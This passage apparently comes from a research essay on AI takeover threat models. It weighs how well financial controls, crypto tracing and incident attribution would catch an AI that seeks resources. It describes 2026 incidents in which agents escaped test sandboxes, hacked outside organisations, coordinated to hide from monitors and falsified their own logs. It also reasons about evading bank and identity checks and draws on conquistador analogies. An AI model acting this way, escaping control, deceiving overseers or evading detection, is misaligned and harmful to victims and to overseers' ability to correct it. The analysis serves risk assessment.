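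By all these estimates, criminals keep nearly all of their money, but an AI might not, because a lot of criminal money never enters a bank. Pietschmann and Walker calculated that only 46% of retail cocaine profits were available for laundering through the financial system, and criminals can spend the rest as cash. An AI can't hold cash itself, so it would have to use accounts, cryptocurrency or a person who held the money for it.

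Seizure figures also leave out the payments that banks refuse and the crimes that people don't attempt because they expect to be caught. Levi (2020), in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*, asks whether the controls are meant to fight laundering as an evil in itself or the crimes that produce the money. If they are meant to prevent those crimes, a low seizure rate might be compatible with success, although it isn't evidence of it.

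### Freezing a transfer in time

The FBI's freezing of fraudulent transfers is a better guide to what happens when somebody notices quickly. Its Recovery Asset Team passes victims' complaints to the banks that received the money and asks them to freeze it. If the money has moved on to another account, the team can try there as well. In 2025, the FBI used this process in 3,900 cases and froze 58% of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to take. Subtracting the FBI's separate domestic total shows how the international cases compared:

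| Destination | Cases | Attempted theft | Frozen | Average per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million (61%) | $233,000 |
| Abroad | 326 | $331 million | $172 million (52%) | $1 million |

The $679 million frozen equals only about 3% of the losses reported to the FBI that year, which is not far from the seizure rates in Europe. The process froze more than half the money in the cases it covered, but the FBI used it in only about one case for every 260 complaints it received. It covered so few because it depends on a victim noticing the fraud early and knowing where the money went.

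A failed theft can spoil the next one. In March 2025, for example, an elderly house buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to an account that a fraudster had named in an email. After the FBI asked for a freeze, it learned that other victims had also paid into the account. A fraudster had told the account's owner, who was also a victim, to forward $1 million to Hong Kong, much as Florêncio and Herley's mules forward money to a thief.

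A month later, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The FBI found a record of the earlier $1.3 million theft attempt and alerted the receiving bank. Because of the earlier freeze, that bank asked the city's bank to confirm the payment instructions. They turned out to be fraudulent, and the city's bank recalled the money. One failed theft can therefore expose others that use the same receiving account, even if the messages to the victims have nothing in common.

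### Closing accounts without recovering much money

A control can recover little money and still close most of the accounts that criminals use. Suppose each payment through an account has an independent 2% chance of being detected, and the bank then freezes that payment and closes the account. In the long run, the bank freezes about 2% of the money, but an account has only about a 13% chance (0.98^100) of surviving 100 payments.

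So a control that looks useless when a government adds up the money can still seem severe to somebody who relies on one account. A large criminal organisation can replace closed accounts by recruiting more mules. An AI whose only account belonged to its only human helper would have to start again if that account were closed, perhaps after the police had questioned the helper.

Payments that look ordinary are much safer. If the risk were 0.02% per payment instead of 2%, an account that received one payment a day would have a 93% chance of lasting the year. A freelancer who really sells logos has invoices, satisfied customers and a steady income, so the controls are a bigger obstacle to an AI that steals than to one that works, whose main difficulty is the identity check at the start.

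### Cryptocurrency

Anyone can set up a cryptocurrency wallet with free software and no identity document, so an AI could hold cryptocurrency without a human helper. Identity checks apply mainly at the exchanges that swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, which in the United States and the EU must verify their customers much as banks do. The AI would face those checks when it wanted dollars, but could avoid them by paying sellers who accept cryptocurrency.

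Most cryptocurrencies record every transaction on a public ledger. Investigators can follow stolen coins from wallet to wallet, sometimes years later, until the coins reach an exchange that has verified its customer's identity. Monero, the currency that cryptojackers mined, hides the transaction details needed for this tracing.

Stablecoins, tokens designed to keep the value of an ordinary currency, are easier to stop than bitcoin. Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest, can freeze the tokens in a particular wallet, even if its owner has never shown anybody an ID. Bitcoin has no issuer who could do this. A freeze works only if someone identifies the wallet before the thief empties it. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) notes that money laundered by newer digital methods can disappear before anyone seizes it, even if the authorities have detected the transaction, and that the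 launderers may remain unknown.

Most estimates of criminal money in cryptocurrency come from companies such as Chainalysis and TRM Labs, which sell tracing tools to exchanges and governments. These companies benefit if the problem looks large and traceable. Their totals also depend on which wallets they have linked to crime, and leave out any criminal money they haven't identified.

The FBI doesn't sell such a product, but its figures include only losses that victims report. In 2025, complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion in losses, or 54% of the total. The FBI also tries to warn people who are still paying into fake cryptocurrency investments. It contacted 3,780 of them in 2025, and 78% hadn't realised that anything was wrong. If a victim stops replying after a warning, the fraudster may never learn why. The FBI estimates that these warnings saved victims $226 million,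 about $60,000 each, though it can't know how much more they would have sent.

### Borrowed and invented identities

Deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or voices made with AI) could help an AI pass a remote identity check. A related threat is the synthetic identity, which combines real and invented details to create a person who doesn't exist. The FBI has found that scammers use AI to make deepfake videos and fake profiles and to clone voices and IDs, according to Tom's Hardware's *$21 billion stolen from more than 1 million Americans due to cybercrime*.

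Complaints of identity theft to the FBI rose by 48% in 2025, from 21,403 to 31,675, while losses rose by only 7%, to $186 million. The complaints cover many uses of stolen identities, with or without AI, so they don't show how often a fake face passes a bank's identity check. They are especially likely to miss synthetic identities, because when an identity matches no real person, nobody receives an unexpected bank statement and complains.

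Criminals may also get more from an account whose owner has already passed the checks. In one kind of account takeover, they pose as a bank's support staff and trick customers into giving them access. The FBI received only about 4,700 complaints about this in 2025, but the losses were $360 million, nearly twice those from identity theft. The two categories may overlap, and the comparison leaves out accounts that criminals opened without anyone complaining, but tricking customers seems to be at least as useful to criminals as impersonating them.

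The North Korean IT workers passed employers' identity checks by using the identities of real Americans, and people in the United States received the laptops that employers sent them. An AI could perhaps generate a convincing face for a video call by itself, but it would still need an address for the laptop and a bank account for the salary.

### Identity rules for cloud customers

An AI would face lighter checks when renting a server than when opening a bank account. Cloud providers have commercial reasons to check that a customer can pay, but this is different from checking who the customer is.

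In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, three years after a presidential order first called for such a rule. The proposal would also require providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used for cyberattacks.

This reporting duty concerned training, so it would not apply to an AI that rented eight chips to run a copy of itself. The identity check would matter more, but only if the AI rented as a foreign customer. The AI would look like a domestic customer if it had an American helper or a stolen American identity. A thief using a hijacked cloud account would avoid the check, since the real customer had already passed it. Like the checks at a bank, the proposed rule would mostly test whether an AI could find a person to act on its behalf.

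### Why larger sums require more knowledge

An AI that receives $200 for a logo needs little more than an account in a real person's name. Banks handle so many payments of this size that they can't investigate most of them, and if the AI makes a mistake, it might lose only one account.

Larger sums give more people a reason to investigate. The average case in which the FBI tried to freeze a transfer involved about $298,000, 14 times the average loss per complaint. A bank that receives $10 million for a new company will want to know who owns the company, where the money came from and how it will be spent. If the company then buys a business or a large amount of computing power, the seller may ask similar questions. The answers have to agree with each other and with tax returns, company registers and other banks' records, which the AI doesn't control. The AI therefore needs situated knowledge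 of what each institution already has on file and what that institution considers normal for that kind of customer.

The AI could buy some of this knowledge by hiring lawyers and accountants, who regularly set up companies and deal with banks and know which questions to expect. In many countries, though, they must verify their clients' identities and report suspicions themselves, so hiring them creates another way for the AI to be detected.

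A record of real business is a better substitute for knowledge. If a company has sold translations for five years, its tax returns, invoices and bank statements already agree because they record the same sales. An AI that built such a company could answer most of the bank's questions without studying the bank. An AI that stole $10 million last week would have to invent five years of matching records.

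## Whether failed attempts are noticed and traced to an AI

A bank that closes an account over suspicious payments may never learn whether a person or an AI was behind them. If it was an AI, it loses the account but can try again through somebody else's. Sceptics who expect clumsy AIs to fail in public need four things to happen: an attempt fails, someone notices, someone traces it to an AI acting on its own, and people respond in a way that stops the AI or makes its next attempt much harder.

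In the earlier calculation, q was the chance that defenders catch a failure and end the AI's plan. It combines three separate chances. Let n be the chance that someone notices a failure, t the chance that someone then traces it to the AI, and w the chance that the response works:

q = n × t × w

Suppose people notice half of an AI's failures, trace a tenth of those to the AI, and stop it in 40% of the cases they trace. Then q, the chance that a given failure gets the AI stopped, is 2%, and an AI that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 34% chance of succeeding before anyone stops it. If people noticed every failure, its chance would fall to 20%. If they noticed half but traced all of those, it would fall to 5%. I invented these numbers to illustrate why noticing failures isn't enough if people rarely trace them to the AI.

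The formula leaves out responses that don't depend on knowing the cause, such as closing an account or fixing a weak password. These make the next attempt harder without ending the plan.

### Why ordinary crime is good cover

The FBI received about 2,760 complaints of internet crime a day in 2025. If an AI's failed frauds led to ten more a day, the total would rise by less than half a percent. Many failures wouldn't produce a complaint, because someone who ignores a scam has lost nothing. Investigators would also have no stolen money to trace.

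Even when investigators trace the money, they may reach only a money mule, who may not know whether a person or an AI recruited her.

Signs that an AI took part in a scam don't prove that it acted on its own either, since criminals use AI too. Suppose that of every 10,000 scams involving AI, one comes from an AI acting on its own and people run the rest. If investigators found a clue 100 times as common in the AI's scams as in those run by people, the odds that no person was in charge would still be only about 1 to 100.

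Break-ins have the same problem. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* describes a criminal campaign that the security firm GreyNoise reported in September 2026. The attackers used AI to break into at least 440 installations of a print-management program, at 395 organisations in 48 countries. At one American high school, an attacker took control of the network seven minutes after getting in. People had directed the attack, though its speed might once have suggested that a machine was acting alone.

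### An agent that mined cryptocurrency during training

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team with links to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a case in which an AI's behaviour looked like ordinary crime. The team was training an agent called ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training strengthens the ones that earn rewards. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, and some like attempts to reach other parts of the internal network.

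The researchers first treated this as a conventional security incident, such as a badly configured control or a break-in from outside, which was sensible because thieves often install miners on other people's cloud machines. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The researchers compared the times of the firewall alerts with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes when ROME was running code. The logs showed that the model had started the steps that led to the traffic.

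ROME diverted processors from training to cryptocurrency mining. In another case, it opened a connection to an outside computer, which could have weakened the team's control over its own network. Neither action was in ROME's task instructions or needed to complete the tasks.

The paper documents these actions well but reveals little about why ROME took them. The researchers call them "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. They don't report how much cryptocurrency ROME mined, who would have received it, or any reasoning in which the agent planned to use it. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* implies a motive by calling the mining a "side hustle", as though ROME wanted an income. An agent saving money for a later plan would have set off the same alerts, but so might one that had discovered mining by trial and error.

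Training records matter more than motive in tracing an attempt to an AI. The firewall showed that something was wrong, but the researchers needed ROME's logs to learn that ROME was responsible. If ROME had been running on a hijacked cloud account, the owner would probably have found a cryptocurrency miner, deleted it and blamed a thief.

### The incidents of 2026

Several AI agents got into other organisations' systems in 2026. The table shows how long people took to notice each intrusion, find its cause and make it public.

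| Incident | Happened | First noticed | Traced to the company's AI | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | 23–24 July, by Anthropic | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents and a German wiki | By June | By June, by moderators | By September | September |
| OpenAI's agent and an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August, by OpenAI | August | 24 September |
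| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | 20 July, by OpenAI | 21 July |

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's technical report shows that its staff saw warnings well before the attack. In late May, one team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents in a hacking test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test, and they let the agents continue.

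On 4 July, the agents overloaded an internal service that supplied them with software. Staff discovered the next day that agents had taken control of it. The staff took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents found another way onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught an attack by an autonomous AI agent but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Two days later, a new alert led OpenAI's staff to look more closely at their agents, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already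 replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating. The companies traced the attack to OpenAI's agents by comparing evidence.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined messages and records provided by OpenAI. Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack, mainly to find out how a test was scored. They were not seeking money or power. Some agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. An AI's logs can therefore be partly unreliable even when they are the best evidence of what it did.

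On the German wiki, an obvious clue didn't settle who was responsible. AI agents made more than 15,000 edits there, sharing tips on cheating and on hiding from human monitors, as Fortune (2026) reported. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher, but anyone can choose such a name. Moderators began deleting the pages in June, which didn't require finding out who wrote them, and one agent responded by posting a way for the others to find a backup page. Outside researchers publicly linked the edits to OpenAI in September. The company may have known earlier, because the edits had stopped abruptly after visits from people or systems with ties to OpenAI.

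### Victims who noticed nothing

In the Medicare case, the Australian government didn't notice the break-in and found out only because OpenAI told it. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when a government website repeatedly refused it access to some information. The agent got around the blocks and reached files that weren't public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

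OpenAI discovered the breach in August, during a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, OpenAI sent its warning on 10 September to a public inbox that staff checked once a day and often received hoaxes. The department took another five days to report the breach to the country's cyber security centre, even though the warning came directly from the company responsible.

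Anthropic also found its incidents by looking for them. After OpenAI's announcement, it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identifies six runs, about one in 23,500, in which models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of its announcement hadn't noticed anything.

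In one of the runs, a model tried to register an email account so that it could publish malicious software. Registration required a phone number, and the model couldn't find a free one. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, all of which failed, and then found an email provider that didn't require a number.

This is the closest any of these incidents came to the opening step of a takeover scenario, and it supports the view that an AI can recover from failure in the early steps. The model lost nothing by failing to get money, and it carried on by another route. Nobody seems to have recognised what it had done until Anthropic read the records. The public site where the model published its program removed it automatically after about an hour, without needing to identify its author as an AI. By then the program had run on 15 computers.

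In October 2026, India's cybersecurity agency reported that AI models under test had broken into Indian organisations' systems and read confidential records. None of the organisations had detected the break-ins before the AI companies told them, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026).

### Would an outside AI be easier or harder to catch?

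In most of these cases, attribution was easier than it would be for an AI outside its developer's control. Anthropic could search its models' transcripts, and OpenAI could examine files on its own servers. An AI on a rented server wouldn't send its developer a record of its reasoning. The hosting company might have little more than a customer's name and a record of network traffic, and the victims would have even less.

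The table also leaves out incidents that nobody has noticed. There are probably many, because searches are still turning up incidents that weren't already known. Anthropic didn't know about any of its three until it looked. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Outside researchers were finding more too. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had made close to 30 edits to a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki and had used simple text-sharing sites to coordinate.

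These agents also weren't trying to take over anything, so most had little reason to hide for months. Some named themselves after their developer. An AI that expected people to shut it down might make fewer attempts and leave fewer traces, but it would then lose some of the advantage of trying many times.

In other ways, the table makes detection look harder than it would be for an AI seeking resources, because the victims lost very little that they would notice. Such an AI has to take something or persuade somebody to hand it over, and a person is more likely to notice missing savings than an extra visitor to a statistics website. The German wiki's moderators noticed the agents because the agents had filled its pages with unwanted text. ROME's mining triggered a firewall alert, but the agents that read Indian companies' files triggered no alert that anyone acted on.

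Many of the agents also had their usual safeguards switched off, because the companies wanted to measure what the agents could do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents, and OpenAI says its product safeguards would have classified the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Both companies are vouching for their own products, but an ordinary customer's agent would plausibly face closer monitoring than these did.

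Detection may have improved since July because people are now looking. Anthropic needed two days to find its three incidents, some of which had gone unnoticed for about three months. If strangers challenged an AI, as they did the agent in AISI's test that tried to get harmful code into a public project, someone would now be more likely to suspect that an AI was involved.

Delay matters even when tracing succeeds, because an AI can keep trying until someone stops it. OpenAI began containing its agents nine days after they broke into Hugging Face. An AI that made ten attempts a day, each with a 1% chance of success, would have a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in those nine days. OpenAI took at least six weeks to discover the Medicare breach. Over six weeks, the same AI would have about a 99% chance.

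### How companies and governments responded

OpenAI acted quickly once it knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 20 July it stopped the hacking test and cut off much of the agents' internet access. By 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down all work using the internal model mainly responsible and closely related models. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of that model and models derived from it. The sceptics' argument depends on responses like this, in which tracing one failure leads a company to stop a whole group of AIs.

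On 29 July, staff found another version of the model still running and shut it down. Ten days earlier, agents using a different internal model had found keys and code that the attackers had left on OpenAI's systems and used them to regain control of the software service. Even if every copy of one model is shut down, other models can still find and use what its agents left behind.

OpenAI admits that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. Its staff had enough information to stop the agents on 27 June, so the Hugging Face attack depended on a wrong decision as well as the agents' skill. Alerts about strange behaviour are easy to dismiss during a hacking test, since the agents are supposed to hack.

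Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it first found signs that models had reached the internet. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the incidents also led to a temporary halt in training, stronger security and organisational changes. ROME's developers created new training examples to teach it to avoid unsafe actions.

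Governments have mostly responded with reviews and advice. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia set up a taskforce to examine how its agencies handle incidents involving AI, and asked for the Medicare portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site. The taskforce's findings will also inform planned legislation on AI standards. On 20 October, three US agencies listed ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting and recovering from incidents with rogue agents, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026).

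These measures should raise the chance that someone notices the next incident and traces it to an AI. They are weaker evidence that a small failure would lead people to stop developing dangerous systems, as titotal hopes warning shots will. OpenAI shut down one family of models and planned to let other work resume case by case, with tighter limits and more monitoring.

Other organisations can also learn only from what companies disclose. Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems and so benefits from concern about them, counted 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12%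 identified the exact model and version. Slow or vague disclosures would make it harder for a bank or website to recognise the same AI's next attempt.

OpenAI could stop its model because the model was running on computers that OpenAI controlled. If a copy had been running on a rented server elsewhere, the company could have identified the model responsible and still not known where the copy was running. Someone would then have had to find the server and persuade its owner to switch it off, possibly before the AI moved to another one.

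## Conquistadors and chartered companies

Small groups have occasionally taken control of large places they hardly knew. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used three such conquests to argue that an AI might do the same. He was replying to people who thought an AI would need godlike technology to take over because it would start with much less power than the rest of the world.

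Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and two years later he controlled its capital. Francisco Pizarro reached the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took its emperor hostage and began a conquest that the Spanish completed in 1572. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, seized several important ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513.

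Kokotajlo thinks the invaders' technology was better than their enemies', but not by much. Men in steel armour still died in battle, and some of Albuquerque's opponents had more cannons than he did. The invaders also fought each other, and Cortés had to defeat a Spanish army sent to arrest him. Most importantly for the sceptic's claim about knowledge, Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he invaded it. The other two knew more, but they still had to learn about local rulers, customs and quarrels as they went.

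To show that technology wasn't the whole explanation, Kokotajlo imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it expertly and leaving. He doubts that they would have taken over Mexico, even though they would have known the place much better than Cortés did. He thinks they would have lacked the strategic and diplomatic skill that the Spaniards had gained from decades of dealing with peoples who were new to them. The Aztecs and Incas, by contrast, had never met anyone like the Spaniards.

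The thought experiment changes more than the invaders' local knowledge. Cortés claimed to speak for a powerful foreign king, which may have helped him get an audience with the emperor. He also belonged to none of the local factions, so the enemies of any one city could join him more easily than they could have joined 500 of its warriors. And by the time he captured the capital, he had spent more than two years learning from local people. Even if the 500 warriors would have failed, a conqueror may still need local knowledge, because their failure would show only that local knowledge and good weapons aren't enough.

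### The disease objection

Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that disease was the main reason the conquistadors won. An epidemic, probably smallpox, killed the Inca emperor and his heir a few years before Pizarro's conquest, and two other sons then fought a civil war over the throne. Smallpox also struck the Aztecs during their war with Cortés. Barnett argued that an empire that loses most of its people stops functioning, because the chain of command collapses.

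Kokotajlo replied that disease didn't help Albuquerque, and that even after losing 90% of their people, the American empires would have vastly outnumbered the forces that attacked them. He reasoned that if a small group can normally defeat a society 10,000 times its size, accounting for disease might reduce that to 1,000 times, which would still be remarkable. He added that such conquests might need a period of chaos, but withdrew this caveat after reading three histories.

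In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo wrote down what he expected to find in William Prescott's nineteenth-century account of the conquests of Mexico and Peru, and he later graded his predictions. He concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of succeeding without the epidemic, and possibly more than 50%. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that Prescott lacked many documents that historians have now, and recommended newer books.

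The objection is stronger for Peru than for Mexico. Pizarro exploited a civil war that the epidemic had probably caused, whereas Cortés made his most important alliance about a year before smallpox reached the Aztec capital. Where disease did decide the outcome, the conquest provides little evidence for or against the importance of knowledge, because a badly informed invader could have won too.

### How Cortés learned about Mexico

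Cortés had lived in the Spanish Caribbean for about 15 years before he invaded Mexico. Expeditions from Cuba had explored the Mexican coast in 1517 and 1518, and the second had traded for gold and heard of a powerful state inland. Some of its members, including its chief pilot, sailed with Cortés. So he knew where to land and had reason to think the voyage would be worthwhile, but he knew almost nothing about Aztec politics and couldn't speak the language.

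Cortés had two interpreters within about two months of leaving Cuba. Jerónimo de Aguilar was a Spanish clergyman who had survived a shipwreck in 1511 and lived among the Maya for eight years. Cortés heard of Spaniards in the area and sent for them. Malintzin, also known as La Malinche, was an enslaved woman who spoke both Maya and Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. Maya leaders gave her to Cortés, along with 19 other women, after he defeated them in battle. Cortés spoke Spanish to Aguilar, who spoke Maya to Malintzin, who spoke Nahuatl to Nahuatl speakers. She soon learned Spanish, and Cortés no longer needed Aguilar to translate.

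In *The Conquest of America* (1982), the literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov argued that Cortés looked for information before he looked for gold, and that finding an interpreter was his first important act. In Todorov's view, Cortés won largely because he understood the Aztecs better than they understood him.

Todorov is convincing about Cortés but less so about the Aztecs. Kokotajlo was surprised to read in Prescott how good the Aztecs were at gathering intelligence. They had detailed reports on the Spaniards from the moment the Spaniards arrived. The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, also rejects the idea that the Aztecs fatally misunderstood the invaders. They did lack experience of Spanish warfare. According to Kokotajlo's reading of Prescott, they didn't appreciate what cannons and boats could do until they saw them in action, and they never fully mastered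 using pikes against horses.

In Cempoala, near the coast, local leaders complained to Cortés about Aztec taxes and told him who else hated the empire. They recommended marching through Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had never conquered. Within a few months of landing, Cortés had learned about the empire's main political weakness from people who wanted him to use it.

Their advice was good, but following it nearly got Cortés killed. The Tlaxcalans fought him for about two weeks before their leaders decided that he would be more useful as an ally. He needed them even more the following year. While he was away from the capital, his deputy massacred Aztec nobles at a religious festival and provoked an uprising. The Spaniards had to fight their way out and lost several hundred men. The Tlaxcalans took in the survivors, although they could easily have killed them. Cortés lost the city because the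 Spaniards misjudged what local people would tolerate, and he recovered only because the Tlaxcalans still had a use for him.

By the final assault in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so at most about one soldier in 80 was Spanish. Restall writes that many native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. The allies knew the roads, the food supplies and the enemy, and Cortés could benefit from this knowledge without learning it all himself.

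In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo similarly describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which a conqueror starts small and each victory brings allies for the next battle. This is close to the premise that gains from early steps can buy or reveal the knowledge that later steps need.

### Pizarro's first two attempts

Pizarro's victory over the Incas came on his third expedition. The first left Panama in 1524 and turned back on the coast of what is now Colombia. Its men had suffered hunger and injuries and gained little. On the second, between 1526 and 1528, one of his pilots captured a trading raft carrying fine cloth, gold and silver, the first good evidence of a rich society further south. The Spaniards kept some of the people on board to train as interpreters. Pizarro later visited the Inca city of Tumbes and took more young men for the same purpose.

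Pizarro then went to Spain to obtain a royal licence. According to Kokotajlo's later reading, he also interviewed Cortés, who had held an emperor hostage nine years earlier. When Pizarro returned to Peru, he had interpreters, a rough idea of the coast and a method that had worked in Mexico. He spent more than a year moving along the coast before marching inland, and found out about the civil war on the way.

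The Inca emperor, Atahualpa, had not heard of the conquest of Mexico. He let the Spaniards pass his defences and came to meet them with thousands of mostly unarmed attendants. Pizarro captured him and held him for about eight months, gaining both gold and information. During that time, a few Spaniards travelled to the capital, Cuzco, under Atahualpa's protection and saw how the empire worked.

Even then, Pizarro didn't know enough to govern alone, so he ruled through Inca nobles and relied on peoples the Incas had conquered, some of whom had recently fought against Atahualpa. In 1536 his puppet emperor, Manco Inca, rebelled and besieged Cuzco, where fewer than 200 Spaniards survived with the help of native allies. In *Inca Apocalypse* (2020), the archaeologist R. Alan Covey presents the conquest as a long and uncertain process instead of a single victory over Atahualpa.

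Eight years passed between Pizarro's first voyage and the capture of Atahualpa. He could recover from his earlier failures because the Incas didn't know that he was planning to come back. His early voyages were forgiving steps, in that he lost men and money but could still try again. He also learned more from them than the Incas did.

### The Portuguese in the Indian Ocean

Albuquerque is the weakest example of a conqueror who knew little. When he sailed in 1506, the Portuguese had been exploring the African coast for most of a century and had sent fleets to India almost every year since 1500. He had gone to India himself in 1503.

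Some of the earlier visitors were ignorant. When Vasco da Gama reached the Indian city of Calicut in 1498, he offered its ruler gifts that included hats, wash basins, sugar and honey. Officials laughed and told him that the poorest merchant from Mecca gave more. Gama also mistook a Hindu temple for a church. But he found a North African merchant who spoke Spanish, and left with a cargo of spices and a much better idea of what Indian merchants wanted.

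Albuquerque had local help with his biggest conquests. In 1510 an Indian pirate named Timoji told him that Goa was poorly defended and joined him in attacking it. Albuquerque took the city, lost it within a few months and took it again in November. Before he attacked Malacca, in what is now Malaysia, a local merchant helped Portuguese prisoners there send him letters describing the city and its defences. He conquered it in 1511.

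Kokotajlo argues that he didn't pick three lucky cases, partly because there was only one Indian Ocean for the Portuguese to try to conquer. But they failed at particular ports. In 1510 they attacked Calicut, where the officer leading the attack was killed and Albuquerque was wounded. In 1513 Albuquerque failed to capture Aden, which he needed to close the Red Sea to rival merchants. In 1521 and 1522, Chinese fleets drove Portuguese ships away from the coast near Guangzhou. The critic who recommended newer books to Kokotajlo also describes the Portuguese in India as one very minor power among many. Albuquerque's record is impressive, but he was probably protected from many of his mistakes because his ships could leave when an attack failed.

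### The East India Company

The English East India Company, a trading firm with a royal charter, had done business in India for about 150 years, so it was no newcomer when Robert Clive won the Battle of Plassey in 1757. Clive, too, was heavily outnumbered, leading about 3,000 Company soldiers against a ruler of Bengal who had about 50,000. The victory gave the Company effective control of one of the richest regions in the world.

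The Company had also lost an earlier war. In 1686 its directors, frustrated by taxes and interference from officials, sent ships and several hundred soldiers to fight the Mughal empire, which ruled most of India. The campaign in Bengal failed, the Mughals seized several of the Company's trading posts, and a Mughal fleet besieged Bombay. In 1690 the Company had to apologise to the emperor Aurangzeb and pay a fine of 150,000 rupees.

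The Company had been trading in India for more than 70 years when it started this war. Its staff knew about cloth, prices and credit, but its directors badly misjudged the emperor's military strength. Knowledge gained in an easy step doesn't necessarily help with a harder one. An AI that had run a translation business for five years would know how its customers pay, but it might have no idea how a government would respond to a threat.

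The East India Company survived its failure because Aurangzeb valued its trade and let it come back. An AI that makes itself useful may similarly get more second chances than a stranger would.

At Plassey the Company had much better information, which came from Bengal's own elite. The Jagat Seths, the region's most powerful bankers, wanted to replace the ruler, Siraj ud-Daulah, and so did Mir Jafar, one of his senior commanders. The Company's agent near the capital negotiated with the plotters and promised to make Mir Jafar ruler. During the battle, Mir Jafar kept most of the army out of the fighting. About two-thirds of Clive's own soldiers were Indian.

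The Company gave the conspirators soldiers, and they gave it access to a government they understood better than it ever could. Plassey is some evidence that people inside a country may invite an outsider into their quarrels because they think they can control it. It is poor evidence that an outsider can learn quickly, because the Company's relationship with the conspirators took generations of trade to develop.

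### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo found his third example by predicting there would be another conquest like those of Cortés and Pizarro, and then searching for one. Finding it suggests that the first two weren't flukes. But a search for conquerors would find some even if most attempts failed, so we can't use it to estimate how likely an ignorant invader was to succeed.

Asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that 6 to 12 parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. If so, two of 8 to 14 expeditions conquered an empire, or 14% to 25%. He adds that the Americas had no other empires like the Aztecs' and Incas' to conquer. This is true, but the men who starved didn't know it, and not knowing which places had an empire was one of the most dangerous gaps in an expedition's knowledge.

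In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cuba's governor had sent to arrest Cortés in 1520, landed in Florida with about 400 people. His pilots thought they were near a river in Mexico that was hundreds of miles away. He sent his ships to look for a harbour and marched inland with 300 men, but the two groups never found each other again. Álvar Núñez Cabeza de Vaca, an officer who survived, wrote that he had warned against going inland without an interpreter. Local people told Narváez, largely by signs, that there was gold in Apalachee, to the north. He found maize there, but no gold. His men built boats to escape along the coast, but storms, hunger and disease killed almost all of them, and only four of the 300 reached Spanish Mexico, eight years after the landing.

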